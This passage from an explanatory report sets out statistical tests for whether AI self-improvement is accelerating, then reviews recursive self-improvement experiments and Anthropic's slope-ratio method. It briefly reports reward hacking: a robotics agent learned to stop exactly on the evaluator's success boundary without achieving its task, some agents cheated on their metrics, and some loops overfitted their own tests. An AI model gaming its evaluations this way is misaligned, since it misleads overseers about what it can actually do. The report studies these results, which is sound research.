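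A one-sided test, which tests only for a rise, has a critical value of 2.92 with three lineages, so the first three lineages would have passed it. The test would be legitimate if the team had registered it in advance, but switching to it after seeing the result would double the chance of a false positive.

If the true trend and spread match the example, a two-sided test has about a 42% chance of a significant result with three lineages, 69% with four, 86% with five and 95% with six. With six lineages, the test would detect a trend half as steep only about 45% of the time. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz estimate that detecting a shift in an average takes roughly four times as much data when the shift is half as large, and much the same applies to the slope of a trend.

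Another quick check, which requires no assumption about how the trends vary, is whether all six lineages trend in the same direction. If rising and falling trends were equally likely, this would happen only one time in 32, or about 3%. With three lineages, it would happen one time in four, so the check could never reach significance.

Each lineage's trend is estimated less precisely when the lineage is very short. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives the example of a slope calculated from a rat's three sessions on a rotating rod, which can change dramatically if the rat slips once.

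The six lineages show that gains are rising, but the rate is still uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the trend runs from 0.015 to 0.055. If the first gain is 0.20 and gains then grow by 10% a round, the trend is about 0.023, which is inside that interval. A team that registered the claim that gains rise by at least 10% a round therefore could not yet say that its results support the claim. With the same average and spread, it would need 13 lineages to say so.

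All six lineages also take the same tests. If the test pool contains a cluster of similar tasks that agents learn to solve at about the fourth generation, every lineage will seem to speed up at that point, and adding more lineages won't correct the error. Splitting the pool in half and repeating the analysis on each half helps guard against this and takes little extra work.

### Comparing the two arms

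The average trend in the frozen arm is −0.015. If its trends vary as much as those in the recursive arm, t is about −1.9, so the decline isn't significant. A significant trend in one arm but not the other doesn't show that the arms differ, so the team has to test the difference directly.

For each pair of runs, the team subtracts the frozen trend from the recursive trend, and runs a t-test on the six differences. The differences average 0.050, with a standard deviation of about 0.021. The two runs in a pair share their first gain, so its noise cancels in the subtraction. With six pairs, t is about 5.9, well above the critical value of 2.57. With three pairs, t would have been about 4.2, just below the critical value of 4.30.

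Unlike the test on the recursive arm alone, this one bears on the effect of recursion.

### A break at a date chosen in advance

Some claims concern a particular moment. A team might give its agents a larger notes file after the fourth round and ask whether the rate of improvement changed. It can fit two straight lines that meet at that round:

score = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − k)

Here k is the round of the change and d is the later slope minus the earlier one. The null hypothesis is that d equals zero. Because the team chose k without looking at the scores, it can use ordinary critical values. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) takes these values from the standard F distribution, in a procedure economists call a Chow test.

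METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) chose its date this way, for reasons outside the data. It named January 2026 as a point when AI's effects on public discoveries might become visible, then looked for changes of slope in many series, though without formal tests. In one of those series, the number of solved Erdős problems (a large collection of open questions in mathematics), growth seems to have sped up in 2024 and again in 2026. A test for a break in January 2026 could therefore give a significant result partly because of the earlier speed-up.

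In *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, Boldea and Hall (2025) give the same warning about known dates in general. A series that accelerates smoothly will also tend to fail the test, because its later part is steeper than its earlier part wherever the team puts the break. A significant d is evidence that the rate changed, but not that the larger notes file caused the change.

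### A break chosen from the data

If nobody can name a date for the break beforehand, trying every possible break and keeping the one that fits best makes an impressive result much more likely to arise by chance. Suppose a lineage has ten gains, and the team looks for a shift in the average gain with at least two gains on each side of the break, which allows seven possible positions. For a single position chosen in advance, the test statistic has to exceed 3.84. If the team divides its 5% error rate equally among the seven positions, the threshold rises to about 7.2.

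Dividing the error rate this way is called a Bonferroni correction. It is safe but stricter than necessary, because tests at neighbouring positions use nearly the same data. The usual alternative is the sup-F test, which takes the largest F statistic across the permitted positions and compares it with a critical value calculated for that maximum.

Boldea and Hall describe a common rule that each segment must contain at least 15% of the observations. The rule is useful because false breaks tend to appear near the start or end of a series, where one segment has very few points. They also recommend calculating the critical value by simulation in every case, even when published tables exist. For a single lineage, their procedure works like this:

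1. Fit a model without a break, and save the residuals, the differences between the data and the fit.
2. Multiply each residual by +1 or −1 at random, and add the results back to the fitted values to make an artificial series.
3. Search the artificial series for its best break in exactly the same way as the real one, and record the F statistic.
4. Repeat the second and third steps about 1,000 times.
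5. Call the real break significant if its F statistic is larger than 95% of the artificial ones.

If most of the noise is inherited luck, the team should apply these steps to the gains instead of the scores, because the errors in the gains are then independent.

Without a correction, false alarms are common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fitted a two-piece line to simulated capability scores, estimated the break from the data, and reported an acceleration whenever the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and 14 to 54% of the time depending on the conditions. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and suggest using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Anthropic adapted it for Claude Mythos Preview and obtained slope ratios from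 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three breakpoints it used.

Searching the data for the position of a break also tends to exaggerate the change. In one simulation by Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz, the test had about a 50% chance of detecting a real shift, and when it did, it overestimated the shift by 62% on average. This happens partly because a shift in a small sample passes the test only when chance has made it look larger, and partly because the search tends to pick the position where the difference is greatest. When the chance of detection was above 97%, the overestimate fell to 6–7%.

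The estimated break date may not correspond to any event. Vera-Valdés proves that, given enough data, a break test will find a break even in a series that accelerates smoothly. A team that wants to know whether the rate is rising should test for curvature, and use break tests only when it has some reason to expect a sudden change.

### Comparing curves on held-back generations

The tests so far can reject a constant rate, but they don't show whether growth is exponential, faster than exponential or approaching a ceiling. To tell these apart, a team can fit several curves to the early generations and check how well each predicts the later ones. Holding back the later generations matters because a curve with more adjustable parameters will nearly always fit the existing data better, even if it predicts badly.

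Here are four curves fitted to the original agent and the first four generations in the example's recursive arm. The original agent's score is set to zero, and on this scale the fifth generation's actual score was 1.30.

| Curve | Formula | Prediction for generation 5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| Squared term | a + bt + ct² | 1.27 | 0.03 |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | 1.28 | 0.02 |
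| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (T − t) | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The hyperbola grows faster than an exponential and would reach infinity at time T. It makes the best prediction here, but that isn't a reason to believe in it, because the last three predictions differ by only 0.02 and chance adds noise of about 0.024 to the fifth gain, even after averaging six lineages. The comparison counts against a straight line but can't distinguish between the other curves.

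An S-shaped curve would also do well, because its early part is almost identical to an exponential. Until growth begins to slow, the data contain very little information about the ceiling. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* compared S-shaped and exponential accounts of AI progress. With few models available, it judged the curves by how well they fitted existing data, and it predicted that capabilities would plateau in the near future. Nine months later, METR's time horizons had still not levelled off.

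Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stronger design. It fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI capability. Each fit used only AI models released up to a certain date. Epoch scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, a single straight line did clearly worse than curves or broken lines that allowed progress to speed up. Several of these alternatives did about equally well, so Epoch could not identify a precise growth pattern.

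A ranking of this kind has no null hypothesis and no known false positive rate. Epoch checked the stability of its rankings by removing observations in turn and recording whether the winner changed, but it calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. To estimate the false positive rate, a laboratory team can simulate many lineages with a constant rate and realistic noise, run the whole comparison on each, and count how often a curved model wins by chance. It can also fit the curves to five lineages and predict the sixth, to test whether a pattern carries over to new lineages.

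### Supporting a claim of no acceleration

A non-significant result does not show that the rate is constant. In the example, the first three lineages gave a non-significant result, although the trend was easy to detect with six. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no amount of data can establish that a difference between groups is exactly zero, and the same is true of a trend. But a team can show that any trend is too small to matter.

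It first has to say what would matter. Here, gains that grow by 10% a round have a trend of about 0.023, so the team might treat anything between −0.023 and +0.023 as practically constant. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure with two one-sided tests. One tries to reject trends at or below the lower limit, and the other tries to reject trends at or above the upper limit:

t(lower) = (average trend + 0.023) ÷ standard error

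t(upper) = (average trend − 0.023) ÷ standard error

With six lineages, the team can call the rate practically constant if t(lower) is above 2.02 and t(upper) is below −2.02. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits.

Lakens points out that combining this procedure with an ordinary significance test gives four possible outcomes. They appear below for invented experiments in which the trends have a standard deviation of 0.019:

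| Lineages | Average trend | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.015 to 0.055 | 0.019 to 0.051 | The rate is rising, perhaps by a meaningful amount |
| 6 | 0.002 | −0.018 to 0.022 | −0.014 to 0.018 | The rate is practically constant |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.001 to 0.019 | 0.003 to 0.017 | The rate is rising, but too slowly to matter |
| 3 | 0.035 | −0.012 to 0.082 | 0.003 to 0.067 | Undetermined |

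To rule out a meaningful acceleration, a team needs only the test against the upper limit. A lineage that is slowing down would also pass that test, so passing it doesn't show that the rate is constant. A constant rate also doesn't imply a plateau. To show a plateau, the team has to show with an equivalence test that the late gains are close to zero.

Equivalence tests need about as many lineages as ordinary tests, or slightly more. If the true trend is zero, six lineages will establish equivalence with these limits only about two times in three, and the team needs around eight for an 80% chance. Halving the limits roughly quadruples the number of lineages needed. The team has to register the limits before seeing the data, because widening them afterwards would make it easy to get a favourable result.

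### Repeated looks and several benchmarks

If a team tests its results at the 5% level after every new batch and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive will be much higher than 5%. With five equally spaced tests on the average of all results so far, the chance is about 14%.

Vera-Valdés, for example, repeated the same test for acceleration in the temperature record over 432 overlapping periods, each ending one month later than the last. Without a correction for the repeated tests, acceleration first became significant between 2016 and 2017 in three of the five main datasets. With the correction, it became significant in those three only in 2023 or 2024, between six and seven and a half years later, and it never became significant in the other two. When the effects of El Niño and the solar cycle were left in the data, neither the squared-term test nor the t ×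 log(t) test produced any significant results after correction.

The simplest solution is to analyse the data once, after a fixed number of lineages. If the team needs interim results, it can plan five looks and test each at the 1% level. A less conservative approach is to simulate lineages with a constant rate, apply all five looks to each, and choose a threshold that only 5% of the simulated lineages ever cross.

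Testing several benchmarks creates the same problem. METR examined seven series of records in optimisation and algorithms, including chess engines, file compression and the training of small models. If a researcher tested seven independent series at the 5% level and none had accelerated, there would be a 30% chance that at least one appeared to. The team should either choose one primary benchmark in advance or correct for all of them. Vera-Valdés's correction can be adapted to this case. It simulates the largest statistic across all the tests, so it allows for the overlap between them and is less strict than Bonferroni.

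Agreement between benchmarks is reassuring only if they measure different things. Epoch found acceleration on three measures, but all three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the trend exceeds a chosen value, which is often what people want to know. It starts with a prior, a statement of which trends seemed plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the results.

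Suppose the team's prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, so that trends between about −0.06 and +0.06 seem plausible. After seeing the results from the six recursive lineages, the team would put the probability that the average trend is positive above 99%, and the probability that it exceeds 0.023, equivalent to 10% growth a round, at about 90%. A sceptic whose prior had a standard deviation of 0.01 would also be almost certain that the trend is positive, but would put the chance that it exceeds 0.023 at only about 40%. These figures treat the spread between lineages as known, so they somewhat understate the uncertainty. A team should report results for more than one prior, particularly when it has few lineages.

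Bayesian models can also account for generations being nested within lineages. A single model can estimate the trend in each lineage, the average trend and the variation between lineages, and then predict the trend in a new lineage. With the first prior, a seventh lineage would have about a 95% chance of a rising trend. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) proposes a prediction-based method for analysing biological experiments with the same nested structure.

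A model that treats every generation as independent will understate the uncertainty, whether or not it is Bayesian. If the team checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the probability of acceleration passes 95%, it will raise false alarms more often than if it had fixed the number of lineages in advance. The repeated checks don't change how the team should interpret the final probability, given its prior.

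## What experiments on successive generations have found

Dozens of teams have built loops in which an AI agent rewrites another agent or itself, and nearly all report a better agent at the end. Fewer have checked whether the new agent is also better at improving agents. None of the experiments described here establishes whether the rate of improvement is rising, and even the most replicated one has only five runs per condition. But several include an improver that is kept fixed, a comparison from the same starting point, or a held-out score for every round, and their results rule out some possibilities.

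### The first self-editing programs

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, is close to the simplest possible self-improvement loop. An improver program takes another program and a score to maximise, and prompts a language model for better versions. The improver is then run on its own source code, while the model's weights stay fixed. According to the summary in *Dalek* (2026), mean performance rose over successive iterations with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models.

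STOP also tested the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks with the same initial solutions, making it an early same-start comparison. With GPT-4, the results support the second of the four claims, that the system got better at improving systems. With GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, Chen and colleagues note, the self-improved improver didn't help, so whether the loop works depends on the underlying model, which the loop can't change.

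*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) applied the idea to a whole agent. An earlier system had used one agent to do the tasks and another to improve it. Here a single agent does both, partly so that any gain in coding skill can help with the next edit to its own code, "hopefully compounding". The agent keeps edits that raise its task scores, but higher scores are evidence only for the first claim, that the system got better.

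The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, came from Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. Its theoretical ancestor, the Gödel Machine, would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls that requirement impractical, so the new system makes the change and then tests it. Successors inherit the agent's code, tools and workflow around a frozen language model. The experiment ran for 80 iterations, with one new agent per iteration. Li and colleagues compiled the published scores, including those from runs with one component removed:

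| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Frozen improver | 39% | 28% |
| No archive of earlier agents | 23% | 14% |

On two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the system with a frozen improver gained 19 and 14 points, while the full system gained 30 and 24. Measured in log-odds, the frozen version achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain on both. So recursion, meaning letting the improver itself change, accounts for at most about a third of the improvement.

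The headline scores also somewhat overstate the improvement, because the search used these benchmarks to choose its agents. On the full Polyglot benchmark, most of whose tasks the search did not use, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points compared with the headline gain of 24. An agent that evolved only on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark, so much of its improvement was general. Improvements from evolving on Polyglot transferred weakly to SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose only from 20% to 24.5%.

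Allowing the improver to change also left more agents able to edit code after modification, about 51% in the full system compared with 32.5% when the improver was frozen. This suggests that later agents made fewer destructive edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore supports the first claim well and the second moderately. The table gives only endpoint scores, so we can't tell from it whether gains grew or shrank along the way.

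### Hyperagents and the ability to improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine written by people told each agent what to change about itself, and it was designed for coding. Zhang and colleagues removed that limit in Hyperagents by making the improving procedure part of the editable program. They ran each version five times, for 100 iterations, on two jobs at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions for a simulated robot. These are the median scores on held-out tasks, with 95% intervals:

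| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Frozen improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The frozen improver did much worse here than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, partly because the original improver was so simple that it usually failed to repair the format of the agent's answers. Zhang and colleagues report that the difference between the recursive and frozen runs is significant at the 5% level in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so they must have used a one-sided test, an approximation or a unit of analysis smaller than the run. However, the intervals don't overlap in either column, and in paper review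 they are far apart.

Hyperagents had a higher median than the version that people had customised on both jobs, but the difference was not significant. It made similar progress to the Darwin Gödel Machine on coding, where the latter's fixed routine already worked. The editable improver seems to have replaced the human customisation without clearly improving on it.

Zhang and colleagues measured how well the ability to improve transferred to olympiad mathematics by giving each fixed improver 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The original improver's median gain was 0.0. Improvers from Hyperagents runs gained 0.630 when they started from their own task agent and 0.620 when they started from the original one. Improvers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing, although they had done well in their own fields.

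This is good evidence for the second claim. The improvers had acquired methods that are useful in any field, such as recording scores across generations and keeping notes on what had failed. But the starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the comparison measures both the ability to fix the format and the ability to refine a working grader. The format problem probably explains much of the gap, since an improver that fixed it and did little else would still beat one that never fixed it.

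Progress within a run was uneven. The agent's notes from one run list its accuracy at paper review as 63% in generation 55, 61% in generation 64 and 52% in generation 66, after a correction for excessive harshness had gone too far and the agent was accepting 94% of papers. The archive kept earlier versions, so a bad edit like this didn't end the search.

### AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is one of the most thorough experiments on a single lineage. The agents it improves do AI research by repeatedly editing a piece of code to raise a measured score. Srikanth and colleagues started from a stripped-down research agent running on Gemini 3 Flash. The improver was Weco's production agent, which humans had engineered over two years and which ran on Claude Opus 4.7. It graded each new version on three kinds of work: training machine-learning models, solving programming-contest problems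 and improving other agents.

The main run accepted seven of its 99 rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778 over eight days. By the end, the lineage scored higher than the production agent that was improving it, which scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

Two further runs of the same procedure accepted two and four rewrites. Noise alone would produce about four acceptances, so these numbers are not impressive on their own. The main run accepted five rewrites in the first 49 proposals and two in the remaining 50, but this timing cannot establish a slowdown. Under the noise-only model of Chen and colleagues, about 3.5 of the expected 4.2 acceptances would also fall in the first half, because a record gets harder to break the longer it has stood.

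The case that AIDE² found real improvements therefore depends on the four outside benchmarks, which Srikanth and colleagues used only for agents from the main run. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four:

- **ALE-Bench** has long optimisation problems from programming contests.
- **MLE-Bench** has machine-learning competitions.
- **FML-Bench** has research codebases on topics such as privacy and continual learning.
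- **WeatherBench 2** supplied a weather-forecasting model to improve, a kind of problem that the selection tasks didn't include.

The results on the forecasting problem are hard to explain by lucky selection. The agents from steps 47 and 85 found the same family of changes on every attempt, while the original agent and the production agent each found a comparable solution at most once in three attempts.

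The later half of the run added less than the rising grade suggests. The agent from step 85 did better than the one from step 47 on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench, but worse on MLE-Bench and marginally worse on forecasting. Part of the rise in the grade may also have come from a change in scoring. The scoring script for one selection task crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent carried a patch that prevented this. The patch was a sensible repair, but it means that early and late agents were not scored in quite the same way on that task, a problem the outside benchmarks don't have.

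The agents improved mainly by managing their search and memory better. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent chose among five strategies, from conservative edits to complete rewrites, and every five steps it took its best solution in a different direction. It also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary, which made typical prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. In a separate test, the final agent cheated on its metric less often than the original.

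The production agent wrote every rewrite in the main run, so the run shows improvement without the improver itself being improved. Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive because each accepted agent became the starting point for the next edit, which is a weaker condition than each accepted agent writing the next edit.

Srikanth and colleagues tested the missing step in a same-start trial they call the ignition test. The step-47 agent and the production agent each served as improver in three 50-step runs, all starting from the step-47 agent. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs with the step-47 agent neared their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the researchers consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

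The trial compared the step-47 agent with the production agent, a demanding opponent, and a win would have justified letting the step-47 agent run the loop. The trial leaves open whether the step-47 agent is a better improver than its own ancestor, the stripped-down original, which never acted as an improver. That comparison would test recursive gain more directly, and the gap might be larger and so easier to detect. Both arms of the ignition test finished near 0.78, almost exactly where the main run did. This may be about as far as scaffold changes can take Gemini 3 Flash on those tasks, in which case a better improver would reach that score sooner but not exceed it. On present evidence, AIDE² supports the first claim, leaves the second undecided and doesn't test the third or fourth.

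### Inherited text and trained weights

An agent can also pass only written advice to its successors. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong, 2026) describes RSEA, whose successors inherit a strategy, a list of skills and a set of procedures, all in ordinary language. In each generation, the model attempts some practice tasks and then rewrites all three texts. A new version replaces the best so far only if it scores strictly higher on separate validation tasks. If none does, RSEA returns an empty text and the agent is unchanged.

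On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-only world, the evolved text raised success from 64.6% to 69.3%. Most of the gain came from specific fixes. For example, success on tasks that involve examining an object rose from 6.7% to 26.7% once the text included an instruction to use the desk lamp first. The p-value of 0.015 comes from a test that treats every pairing of task and random seed as a separate observation, so it overstates how well we can predict the result of another evolution run. On the other three benchmarks, RSEA did about as well as the unmodified agent.

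The selection rule mattered more than the text. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the validation check, the agent scored 100% on its practice tasks and 33 points lower on the test. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a rival method without such a check, reached 70.7% on ALFWorld but cut the score on an online-shopping benchmark from 0.43 to 0.14. Practice scores alone would have suggested excellent progress in these cases. RSEA supports the first claim on one benchmark out of four. It provides no evidence about the second claim, because the texts improve the agent at its tasks while the rewriting procedure stays the same in every generation.

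Work that changes weights as well as scaffolds has produced larger gains. In *SIA*, Hebbar and colleagues let a fixed improver either rewrite the scaffold around the open model gpt-oss-120b or train the model further. On LawBench, where the agent chooses among 191 Chinese criminal charges, scaffold changes raised accuracy by 36.5 points before it levelled off at 50.0%. Weight training then raised it to 70.1%. Training also added to the scaffold gains on the other two tasks, which were speeding up a program for graphics processors and removing noise from single-cell genetic data.

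The gains on LawBench would look like a plateau followed by a new period of growth, but the improver had only switched methods and was no better than before. Researchers looking for acceleration in a single lineage could easily mistake such a switch for recursion. *SIA* supports the first claim, with the reservation that its LawBench reward came from the test cases.

### Experiments that exchange the improver

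The best evidence on the second claim comes from experiments that give an old and a new improver the same material. In the review by Chen and colleagues, four studies that claimed a better improver made this comparison on a matched budget. One was STOP, with its mixed results. In the other three, the newer improver won:

- **MetaRSI** made two copies of one released system and improved each with a different improver. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2, nearly half as much again.
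- **Sivia** gave its initial and its learned updating procedure the same parent skill to revise.
- **MASS** compared two generations of a model as designers of workflows for the same tasks. The evidence here is weaker, because gains according to AI judges came with flat results on two benchmarks that run the code, and one of the judges had also generated the practice tasks.

So a successor can be a better improver than its predecessor, at least over one step. Three successes out of four probably overstate how often this happens, because a team whose new improver did worse than the old one would have had less reason to claim it was better.

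Companies' models offer a different way to exchange the improver. Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, gave AI models the same simple agents to improve, with the same budget for testing them, and scored the results on hidden tasks. They report the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

On OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, the starting agent scored 0.341. A normalised gain of 0.59 takes it to about 0.73.

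The 111 runs covered five current models on four benchmarks, as well as older releases on OfficeQA. The gain on OfficeQA rose from each GPT release to the next across five releases, from 0.03 to 0.49. Across five Claude Opus releases, it ranged from 0.37 to 0.59 without rising steadily. Ursekar and colleagues treat differences smaller than 0.045 as noise, and three of the four GPT increases were larger than that.

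Later GPT models are therefore better at improving this particular agent. Their advantage may come partly from thinking for longer, because the budget counted tests of the agent but not the improver's own computation. Each run is a single optimisation that produces one final agent, and no improved agent goes on to improve another. The benchmark also does not measure how much any GPT model contributed to its successor. The results support the second claim for a series of products, but they do not test recursion.

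In the same experiment, changing the model that did the improving moved the normalised gain by 0.142 on average, whereas changing its scaffold, the coding program around it, moved the gain by 0.079. The scaffolds were existing products, so a lineage might evolve something better than any of them. But most of the lineages in this section change only the scaffold, which may be the weaker way to make a better improver.

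### Gains that shrink or reverse

Several experiments stalled early. ECG-RSI, a system for analysing electrocardiograms, went through three rounds of revising how it produces its training data. Chen and colleagues report gains of 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on seven outside benchmarks over the three rounds. Nearly 80% of the total gain came in the first round, and by the third, scores on three of the benchmarks were falling. Measuring the gains on a different scale is unlikely to remove this slowdown. In log-odds, the last gain would match the first only if the benchmarks were about 99% solved by then.

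Scores improved more on the tasks that guided the loop than on held-out tasks. ECG-RSI's error rate on its feedback set fell from 39.63% to 21.33% over the same three rounds. The gap was even wider for the Mendel Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it evolved on, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks.

Other lineages peaked and then declined. DataFoundry did best after two rounds, and one more round cut its score on finance from 66.1 to 58.3. DA-RSIR peaked at round 4. In a robotics experiment, one agent repeatedly passed the tests for accepting a new skill over 123 rounds but never succeeded at the target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the region that the evaluator counted as success.

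In RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for automated research on training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a lower one. A search that continues past its best score can only end lower or tie it, so the figure doesn't show that the agents were getting worse at research. It is still a good reason to save the best version.

Nobody yet knows how common stalls are. Chen and colleagues found 24 studies in which gains on the development tasks carried over to an independent test only partly or not at all. But 64 of the 90 self-described studies of recursive self-improvement lack the paired scores needed to detect such a difference. Stalls also have several possible explanations. The improver may have run out of easy faults to fix, the model inside the scaffold may have reached its limit, or the loop may have begun to overfit its own tests. Only the first two imply that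 useful improvements had become harder to find.

### The nearest tests of a rising rate

A test of a rising rate needs same-start comparisons repeated over several generations, and a few experiments have roughly this form. STOP scored the improver from every iteration. Ishibashi and colleagues applied the generators from iterations 1 to 3 to the same seed model, and another study in the review by Chen and colleagues applied the improvers from rounds 0 to 4 to one initial agent. Later improvers did better in these last two studies, though neither study states that the budgets were equal. The review records the direction of these results but not whether each improver's lead over the one before it grew.

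Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing compounding itself. They took hyperagents that had already evolved on robot rewards and paper review and let them keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations on mathematics grading. A second set of runs started from the original agent. If self-improvement compounds, the experienced hyperagents should pull ahead. Their best graders reached a median of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), against 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for the runs that started from the original agent, but the difference was not significant.

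Even a clear win for the experienced hyperagents would not have established acceleration, because they began with better improvers and could have finished ahead while improving at a constant or falling rate. Comparing this result with the earlier transfer trial is more informative. In that trial, experienced hyperagents with a fixed improver reached 0.630 in 50 iterations. With the improver free to change, they ended at only 0.640 after 200. New graders did face some kind of ceiling, since a specialist program that people had written for the job scored only 0.670. But these runs show no sign of acceleration, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

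The ignition test in AIDE² addresses a related condition. Srikanth and colleagues reason that diminishing returns can turn into accelerating ones only if the agents the loop discovers run it better than the agent that discovered them. A decisive win would have met that condition once. A rising rate of improvement would still have required a series of such wins, large enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of the work.

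The last two of the four claims therefore remain untested in the laboratory. The table compares the main experiments from 2025 and 2026.

| Experiment | Improvement shown | Better improver shown | Rising rate tested | Frozen-improver control | Independent lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Suggested by the frozen run | No | Yes | One archive behind each headline score |
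| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes, in one new field | No; a related test of compounding found no significant difference | Yes | Five per version |
| AIDE² | Yes, on four outside benchmarks | Tested, inconclusive | No | The main run itself had a fixed improver | Three main runs, one of them tested on outside benchmarks |
| RSEA | On one benchmark of four | No | No | The rewriting procedure never changes | Five seeds on ALFWorld |
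| *SIA* | Yes, on three tasks | No | No | The improver never changes | One reported per task |
| MetaRSI | Yes | Yes, over one step | No | No; same-start comparison instead | One pair of copies |
| HarnessOpt-Bench | Yes, in single optimisations | Yes, across GPT releases on one task | No | No; same-start comparison instead | None, since no agent improves its successor |

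## Testing for acceleration in a company's successive models

A laboratory team can rerun its experiment from the same starting agent, but an AI company can't rebuild its series of models. It has built the series only once, with changing staff, computers and methods. Anyone testing whether the company is speeding up therefore has a small number of scores from a single lineage and no control group.

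The team in the earlier laboratory example could see how much lineages differ by chance, so six lineages were enough to show that gains were rising. A single company can estimate the role of chance only from how unevenly its own scores rose in the past. If its researchers happened on an unusually good training method, the curve will bend upward much as it would if AI had sped up their work. The company also cannot realistically run a frozen-improver control. The test can therefore show that models are improving faster per month, but not that they would continue to do so with staff and computation held constant.

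Generations are also hard to separate and date, because companies sell several sizes of model at once and a model exists for some time before customers see it. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it published the system card. When only a couple of months separate one model from the next, moving one point by six weeks can change the slope a lot. Either date will do, as long as the same kind of date is used for every model in the series.

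Researchers can write down what the claim predicts and wait for the next models instead of repeating the experiment. Anthropic's models allow such a test because the company published a method and a first result in April 2026 and has built several models since.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was compressing two years of progress into one, a threshold in its safety policy. It measured progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI or AECI. The procedure has five steps:

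1. Fit the index to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.
2. For each Claude model, keep the score from whichever thinking and effort settings did best.
3. Drop any model that did not beat all the earlier ones, so that only models that advanced the company's frontier remain.
4. Choose one of the remaining models as the breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
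5. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. Repeat this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before the newest.

A slope ratio of 1 means a constant rate. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The company acknowledged that it had fitted its line to few models, but argued that the old trend had been steady enough that a real departure from it would be visible.

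The second step can create a small bias. If each setting's score has an independent chance error of one point, the best of two scores will be about 0.6 points too high on average, and the best of four about 1.0. A company that offers more settings with each new model will therefore appear to improve slightly faster than it does. Higher effort settings also use more computation per task, which the index doesn't hold constant.

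The frontier rule has a larger effect. The laboratory design records a gain of zero when a round produces no better successor, but here such a release is left out of the data. Suppose a company's largest model scores 124, and its next three releases are smaller models that score 114, 118 and 122. None of them counts, so the series ends at 124 until a later model scores higher. The rule makes sense if the claim is about the best model the company can build. However, it keeps a score that is too high by luck and may drop one that is too low.

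### How much the breakpoint matters

The ratios of 1.86 and 4.3 look like very different findings, but one unusually good model can produce both. Take an invented company that releases a model every three months. Its first five models score 100, 103, 106, 109 and 112, a steady one point a month. The sixth scores 124. Here are the slope ratios at the three permitted breakpoints, with the breakpoint model included in both segments:

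| Breakpoint | Scores in the later segment | Later slope, points a month | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third model | 106, 109, 112, 124 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Fourth model | 109, 112, 124 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fifth model | 112, 124 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

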